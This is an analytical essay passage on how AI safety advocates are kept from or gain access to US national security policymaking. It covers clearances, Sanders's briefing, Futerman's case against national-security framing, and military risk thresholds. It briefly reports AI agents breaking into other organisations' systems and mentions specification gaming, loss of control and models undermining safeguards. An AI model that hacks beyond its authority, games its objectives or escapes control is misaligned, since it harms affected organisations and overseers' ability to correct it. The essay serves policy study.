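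Safety advocates can lose access to government even if no official dislikes them. Suppose the NSA finds that a new model can break into a common type of server, and classifies the result because the details would help attackers. An official calls a meeting about what to do and invites people who are cleared to hear the details, such as an engineer from the company that built the model and an analyst from RAND. The researcher who invented the test works for a small non-profit and has no clearance, so the official doesn't invite them. For the next meeting, the official invites people who know what happened at the last one, which excludes the researcher again.

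The exclusion also weakens advocates' public arguments. An official can answer a critic by hinting at secret evidence, and the critic cannot check whether it exists. Guests at the 2023 national security forum discussed faster security clearances, but for technology workers, which would mainly have helped companies and their suppliers.

The government can give safety advocates access by hiring them. Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment, joined the U.S. AI Safety Institute as its head of safety in 2024. Such posts are rare. The Department of Homeland Security received more than 3,000 applications that year for an "AI Corps" of 50 experts, but it wanted them mostly for tasks such as detecting fentanyl at ports. Advocates who receive a security clearance can also lose it, as Oppenheimer did in 1954.

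Company secrecy matters here as well as classification, because most of what outsiders would like to know about frontier AI is companies' private information. METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI agreed, and METR then published its findings, but a company can refuse the next request.

### "Doomers", and who still got a meeting

At the 2023 forum on risk, some guests raised the theory that companies exaggerate the danger to win rules that keep out competitors. Participants told Miller that the group quickly rejected it. In August 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, declared the "doomer" predictions wrong. By October he was publicly endorsing the theory, accusing Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. Trump called the warnings a hoax in 2026, after the companies' own AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

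Other officials can infer from such attacks that meeting an advocate may be embarrassing, but the attacks are weak evidence that anyone lost a meeting. Company leaders still had access. Amodei met the president's chief of staff in April 2026 and signed the White House Accord in September, and between those dates he was in court against the Pentagon. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) describes OpenAI as the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee.

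Independent advocates mostly relied on individual legislators. On 16 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, held a private briefing for members of both houses. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Hinton called that attack a "little Chernobyl". He said Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to set safeguards (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, 2026).

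Sanders invited both parties to the briefing, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican to attend, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), a Korean report that draws on NBC and AFP. Kennedy said even a one per cent chance of AI endangering humanity deserved serious attention. HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) points out that a briefing, unlike a formal hearing, leaves no transcript or sworn testimony. The speakers could reach legislators but could not put claims on the official record that an agency would have to answer.

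By then, a Democrat and a Republican in the House had proposed a bill requiring developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their most capable models, with a procedure for the government to order it. Kennedy tried to pass a similar bill quickly in the Senate, but Rand Paul, a Republican, blocked it. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, hoped to bring forward a bill on catastrophic risk but doubted that the parties would agree. The Hugging Face attack had prompted the House bill and revived the wider talks before Hinton spoke, so the briefing explains little of this activity.

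State legislatures have been more open to safety advocates. In 2024 the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test the largest models for safety and be able to shut them down. The legislature passed it after public hearings, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A narrower law, SB 53, followed in 2025 and covers transparency and incident reporting. State hearings rarely involve classified material, so advocates can usually testify with the same documents as everyone else. The ten-year ban on state AI rules that the House passed in 2025 would have closed off most of this route.

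### Party, lobbying, feuds or security

The change of president is the best explanation for the sudden losses of 2025. It would account for cuts across unrelated subjects, as happened at Homeland Security, and for advocates keeping their allies among Democrats, as the attendance at Hinton's briefing suggests they did. But it cannot explain the guest list for the national security forum of December 2023, when Democrats controlled both the Senate and the White House. If Democratic chairs in the new Congress invite advocates to open hearings but the classified briefings go on without them, secrecy rather than party is keeping advocates out of those briefings.

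Industry lobbying is a plausible explanation for the exclusion because companies also held most of the seats on the Homeland Security board under Biden. If lobbying was the cause, other groups that want costly rules, such as unions, musicians and civil rights groups, should also have lost access, including on subjects unrelated to defence. Lobbying disclosures, calendars of officials' meetings and early drafts of NSPM-11 could show whether companies asked for the exclusion. The companies also disagree with one another, since OpenAI backed the Senate talks and Anthropic had asked for more regulation than Sacks would accept.

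Personal feuds should affect particular people and fade when those people leave or make peace. Anthropic's case partly fits this pattern, because Amodei regained access to the White House while Emil Michael, who had negotiated against him, still kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts. A feud with Anthropic cannot explain how officials treat an unrelated group such as METR, unless they see everyone who worries about AI as one faction. Sacks's successor, Jay Clayton, has no such history with safety advocates, so whom he invites should show how much the feuds mattered.

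Securitization makes a different prediction about people who share an opinion. Suppose two researchers both believe that AI may escape human control, but one works at RAND and has a clearance, while the other works at MIRI and has none. If party or lobbying decides who gets in, their message should count against both of them. If security framing decides it, officials should keep inviting the first and stop inviting the second. The 2023 guest lists are only weak evidence for the security explanation, because they record who came but not what each person believed. Better evidence would be the membership of any body that the Super Intelligence Force sets up and the number of clearances that agencies have sponsored for AI researchers outside the companies.

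## Whether safety advocates should argue in national security terms

An advocate without a security clearance still has to decide how to describe the danger to officials. Suppose a researcher believes that coming models might escape human control and wants a senator on the Armed Services Committee to require tests. She could write that AI threatens everyone, including people in China, that a terrorist might use a badly tested model against an American city, or that the United States will lose to China if its own AI fails. She could ask for the same tests in each case, but the argument about losing to China also gives the senator a reason to vote against any rule that slows American companies.

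Safety advocates have debated since 2024 whether to appeal to national security. Both sides often treat warnings about terrorists and warnings about China as one kind of argument, which makes their disagreement look deeper than it is.

### Dangers that defense officials already work on

CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers, makes its case directly to defense officials. Drexel and Withers thought that officials were overlooking some dangers because public debate had split between existing harms, such as biased software, and quarrels about human extinction, leaving out the dangers in between. They ranked crises by how well governments could cope. A disaster needs a regional response. A catastrophe needs the highest level of state response and at first exceeds what the state can manage. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end civilization or the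 human species.

Many safety advocates consider extinction the worst catastrophic risk. Drexel and Withers set it aside, which let them describe AI catastrophes as versions of problems the government already took seriously, including biological attack, financial collapse and accidental war. Their list of technical causes still includes misalignment problems such as loss of control and specification gaming, in which a system follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose. They wanted better testing of models and careful study of the risks of using AI in fields such as nuclear command and finance. They also told officials that understanding the risks would help the United States compete, since an accident could turn the public against AI.

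Drexel and Withers thought an AI catastrophe was especially likely to start in China, because the Communist Party pushes AI hard, handles crises badly and censors news of accidents. The best-known incidents since then came from American companies' agents. Censorship could be hiding Chinese incidents, so this is weak evidence about which country is more careful. But an official who focused on Beijing because of the claim would have been watching the wrong country in July 2026.

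Safety advocates also have broader reasons to work with security bodies. Testing whether a model helps people make nerve agents requires detailed knowledge of nerve agents, which governments keep secret. Intelligence agencies can hold such information, pay for secure computers and warn a company about spies. Politicians who dislike regulation also trust them. The Trump administration dismissed "AI safety", yet it arranged to examine new models after one proved good at hacking, and the NSA endorsed a definition of an AI control incident. A civilian regulator would have needed a law from Congress to do as much.

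Each of these strengths has a drawback for safety advocates. Secrecy excludes most of them from the discussions. Agencies know how to test for weapons but have far less experience with systems that pursue the wrong goal. And a president trusts these agencies partly because he commands them, so they are poorly placed to press for a slowdown he has rejected.

### Futerman's objection

In July 2024, Gideon Futerman, who later co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, published the fullest early case against the national framing, *Against Aschenbrenner*, under the name Deogin (2024). He was responding to *Situational Awareness*, which he thought was helping to bring about the race it claimed to predict. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in it and six of "humanity". Of its seven uses of "existential", three described a race with China, and only one clearly referred to a danger from AI to the whole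 species.

Futerman thinks the choice of words has consequences, and gives an example. If a country builds a coal plant near its border and the smoke kills ten people a year on the other side, nobody expects the neighbour to bomb the plant. If the country fires a missile that kills five, bombing the launch site becomes a serious option. His argument about AI runs as follows:

1. Protecting a nation usually means military strength, secrecy and a lead over rivals. As Nathan Sears argued from earlier cases, this tends to defeat the mutual restraint that would protect humanity.
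2. Officials who think survival depends on supremacy will not give up a lead to work on safety. They may also see a race where there is none, as Americans did when they feared a Soviet lead in missiles during the Cold War.
3. Advocates who adopt the national account therefore make a pause or a joint international project much harder to achieve, and may endanger ordinary safety rules too.

Step 2 is the most damaging to Aschenbrenner's plan. He needs officials to treat AI as a matter of national survival while they build the lead, and then to stop thinking that way in time to use the lead for safety. Trump's refusal in September 2026 supports Futerman on this point, because Trump cited the American lead as a reason to keep going.

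Another part of the argument has held up less well. Futerman reasoned that if AGI cost far more than companies could pay, only a government that feared for its survival would fund it, so declining to spread that fear would delay AGI. Private investors have since paid for enormous data centres without any such government project. He also thought negotiation might be easier than in 1946 because no country has superintelligence yet, so none would have to give up a monopoly. That is still true, but it will change if one country develops superintelligence.

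### Replies under the post

Futerman's readers disagreed with him in the comments. One accepted that Aschenbrenner could not call his conclusion inevitable because he had ignored the alternatives, but thought the opposite conclusion was not inevitable either and that Aschenbrenner was probably right about what to do.

A second reader objected that Futerman was trying to prove a fact about the world from a definition, because Sears's definition of failure already includes the harm. Futerman admitted that he had worded the point badly, but said he could imagine states acting effectively even if they never accept a threat to humanity as such.

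That admission leaves a large gap in his argument, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) address with examples in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*. A government that fears AI-designed pathogens might require safeguards from its own companies and closer checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which would protect other countries too. A rule requiring companies to guard their model weights against China would also keep the weights from terrorists. National action can also be a first step towards a treaty, as with biological weapons. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells agree with Futerman that national framing does harm when its aim is to beat a rival to the most powerful AI. They conclude that whether the threat is framed as one to the nation or to humanity matters less than which danger a government fears and how it responds.

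Futerman's second critic also asked what else was left to try. The commenter doubted that a Trump administration would accept anything called AI safety, and thought that security officials might have the standing to persuade Republicans. Futerman answered that Republicans care about other things too, and that pessimism about protecting humanity is no reason to back a framing with such a poor record. The commenter then conceded that, although they wanted outreach to security officials and not necessarily a Manhattan Project, they expected the outreach to lead to one more or less inevitably. By late 2026 there was no such project, because Congress had not funded one.

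Another reader suggested that the main disagreement may be about how hard alignment is. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a year or two would give enough time to make superintelligence safe. Anyone who agrees loses little by helping the United States get ahead. Someone who thinks the problem could take decades needs a long halt that includes China, which the national security framing makes harder to get. Much of the dispute over language comes from these different estimates, which nobody can yet check.

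### How a risk threshold works

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, object for a different reason in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They worry less about a race than about soldiers and civilians who depend on equipment that doesn't work. They argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have helped weaken the rules engineers use to decide whether a military system is safe enough.

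Those rules rely on risk thresholds, levels of risk above which somebody has to act and below which people may accept the danger. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped develop such thresholds for nuclear power. He proposed that a nuclear plant should expose a person to at most about one chance in 10,000 of death each year, roughly the risk people already accept in everyday life.

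The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) sets out the American armed forces' own standard, MIL-STD-882. It classes any hazard that could kill someone as catastrophic, however unlikely, such as a mechanical arm that loads shells in a tank and could crush a crew member. Engineers then estimate the chance of such an accident during the life of one tank. The table uses the standard's example figures to show how that chance changes the outcome for a catastrophic hazard. A separate Pentagon instruction names the officials who can accept the risk.

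| Chance of a death over the life of one tank | Level of risk | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 or more | High | The service's top acquisition official |
| Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
| Less than 1 in a million | Medium | The manager of the programme |

Suppose the estimate is 1 in 500. The engineers first try to design the danger out. If they can't, they add a device that stops the arm whenever a hand is near it, and test it. If the chance falls to 1 in 50,000, the risk moves from high to serious and a less senior official can sign for it. The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the responsible official will accept without further precautions, so it can permit a risky weapon, but a named person must answer for a hazard that someone has written down and measured.

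Software failure rates are harder to estimate, so the standard requires more thorough checks the more control the software has and the worse the result could be. Software that can cause a death without any human action gets the strictest checks. A program that only advises an operator gets less thorough ones, so AI that suggests targets while an officer gives the order can be checked less thoroughly than AI that acts alone.

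Engineers assessing a language model that translates intercepted messages for an intelligence unit would need to know how often it misreads the relevant dialect when doing that job over a bad connection. They could not learn this from a high score on general puzzles or a test showing that the model refuses to explain nerve agents. Errors also add up across steps. If software transcribes a call, translates it, matches the speaker to a name and estimates who else is in the building, and each step is independently right 95 per cent of the time, all four are right only about 81 per cent of the time.

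### Whether talk of extinction lowered the thresholds

The argument of Khlaaf and Myers West has five steps:

1. In a democracy, elected institutions should decide how much risk is acceptable, and technical experts should measure it.
2. No institution has made that decision for AI models.
3. AI companies and safety organisations filled the gap with their own tests, and justified them by the danger of extinction and the race with China.
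4. They took over the vocabulary of safety engineering and changed what it meant.
5. Military buyers see familiar words and may approve systems that never met the older standards.

There is good evidence for the fourth step. Engineers use "safety case" to mean a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting. AI companies now use the term, or a close relative of it, for a claim that a model will not undermine its safeguards or cause a large catastrophe, without specifying a use or giving a figure for the likelihood. Red-teaming in computer security means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds, but at AI companies it mostly means trying to get harmful answers out of a model.

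The evidence for the fifth step is much thinner. Khlaaf and Myers West's main American case is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up in 2023 to work out how to evaluate models like ChatGPT. It tested general capabilities instead of starting from military safety practice, and when it ended in December 2024, a new office for rapid experiments followed. But the Navy's chief information officer had advised against using commercial models in operations, so the old caution had not disappeared. Khlaaf and Myers West do not name a system that MIL-STD-882 would have stopped but a company's test let through, and they do not compare approvals before and after the talk of extinction began.

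Other causes could have produced the same result. The task force started nine months after ChatGPT came out, when large organisations were trying the technology and companies wanted contracts. Khlaaf and Myers West also cite the Israeli army, which used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls in Gaza despite the models' known weakness in Arabic. That is a serious example of poor testing, but Israeli commanders were fighting a war and had reason to hurry without any persuasion from American safety organisations.

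Vice President Vance said in Paris that nobody will win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety." Khlaaf and Myers West think that talk of alignment had separated the word "safety" from things like reliable power stations, which made the word easy to mock. That is plausible, but Vance was rejecting safety advocates, so his remark can also be read as evidence against their influence.

The charge is stronger if one separates the race from the fear of extinction. Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026, issued after the paper, put speed ahead of alignment. This came close to officially lowering a threshold, and he justified it by citing a military race. Some people who warn of catastrophe have also promoted the race. Khlaaf and Myers West cite a January 2025 article by Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, titled "Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage". The paper's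 criticism applies to advocates who make both arguments, but mostly not to those who want every country to slow down.

Their first step also fits poorly with the military standard they defend. A committee chose the figures in MIL-STD-882 without public deliberation, and the limit of one in a million came from munitions work, where it seemed almost unattainable. The officials who accept the risks answer to elected leaders, but only through several levels of authority. The standard does require an official to sign for a specific hazard, and safety advocates could ask for the same when the Pentagon puts a model into a weapon or a command centre. The agreed public thresholds that Khlaaf and Myers West want would, by their own account, take years or decades, too long to help anyone who expects dangerous systems sooner.

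### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells come closest to saying how advocates should talk. They coded passages by theme in 25 American texts from government bodies, technical experts, CNN and *The New York Times*, and found that "security" covers different ways of speaking, which justify different measures.

| Way of speaking | What it describes | What it justifies | Example |
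|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Direct harm to something that must survive, often from a named enemy | Exceptional measures and secrecy | A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI |
| Risk | Conditions that could lead to harm | Precautions and safety margins | President Biden's 2023 order on AI |
| Ordinary politics | A problem that a government can manage | Trade-offs with other goals | A 2024 State Department speech |

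The commission's report mentioned China 696 times. Military themes made up about 11 per cent of its coded passages and regulation 3 per cent, compared with under 2 per cent and 20 per cent in Biden's order. AI can also be described as a threat or a risk to humanity as a whole. The 2023 statement on extinction describes a threat to everyone, while scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, describe a risk that research and international rules could mostly reduce.

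Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer the language of risk and want governments eventually to handle AI through ordinary regulation. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on training and test results, much as drug companies and aircraft makers already do, and the government did not need an emergency to justify it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think a system in which the state registers and controls every model above some level of capability would probably need a security claim first. They also acknowledge that risk language can make insecurity feel permanent and accustom people to being watched.

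Their study provides better evidence about language than about its effects. The commission and the White House had different jobs, and their documents came out under different presidents, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the institution from that of the party in power. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells acknowledge that their evidence on party is inconclusive. They also did not measure whether risk language led to safer AI.

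Recent evidence for their preference is mixed. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists gains that advocates made by working inside governments, including Biden's executive order, the British institute and testing rules in the EU's AI Act, and calls them fragile. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Security language did not protect everything either, since the American testing centre lost its work on control.

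### Advocates who moved

Some of the clearest changes of mind came in the comments on Futerman's post. One reader had finished *Situational Awareness* convinced that national security was probably the most promising path, but said Futerman's post had left them a little chastened. The commenter who had objected to Futerman's definition was moving towards Aschenbrenner's view, because political opposition seemed to block every other approach.

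Better-known advocates have tended to change emphasis without saying they had changed their minds. Dan Hendrycks's organisation published the 2023 statement on extinction, and two years later he wrote about how great powers could deter one another. His paper quotes the statement, so he presumably sees no conflict. Amodei moved partly in the opposite direction. In January 2025 he urged Trump to keep America's advantage, and by September 2026 he was asking for a slower pace, though still with limits on chips for China.

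Others distrusted the new vocabulary from the start. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), from the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, warned that the British institute's new name might mark a dangerous narrowing. It explained that in English, "safety" means preventing harm in general, while "security" implies an attacker. Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both. An American advocate who switches from "safety" to "security" to win over Congress may therefore sound no different in Beijing, where the resulting policies will matter more than the word.

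In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Anton Leicht argued in March 2025 that AI decisions were not bound to move into the national security world, and that people should stop assuming they were. In *Locked Down*, he accepts that AI poses real security risks and says it is good to take them seriously, but he fears that frontier AI will end up in the hands of intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees. He proposes sharing control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outsiders.

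Under this approach, the researcher writing to her senator would warn about terrorists or uncontrollable models, leave out the race with China, and ask that a civilian agency and Congress, as well as the NSA, see the test results. The administration was not offering this in late 2026, when the White House planned to take over senior staff from the civilian testing centre.
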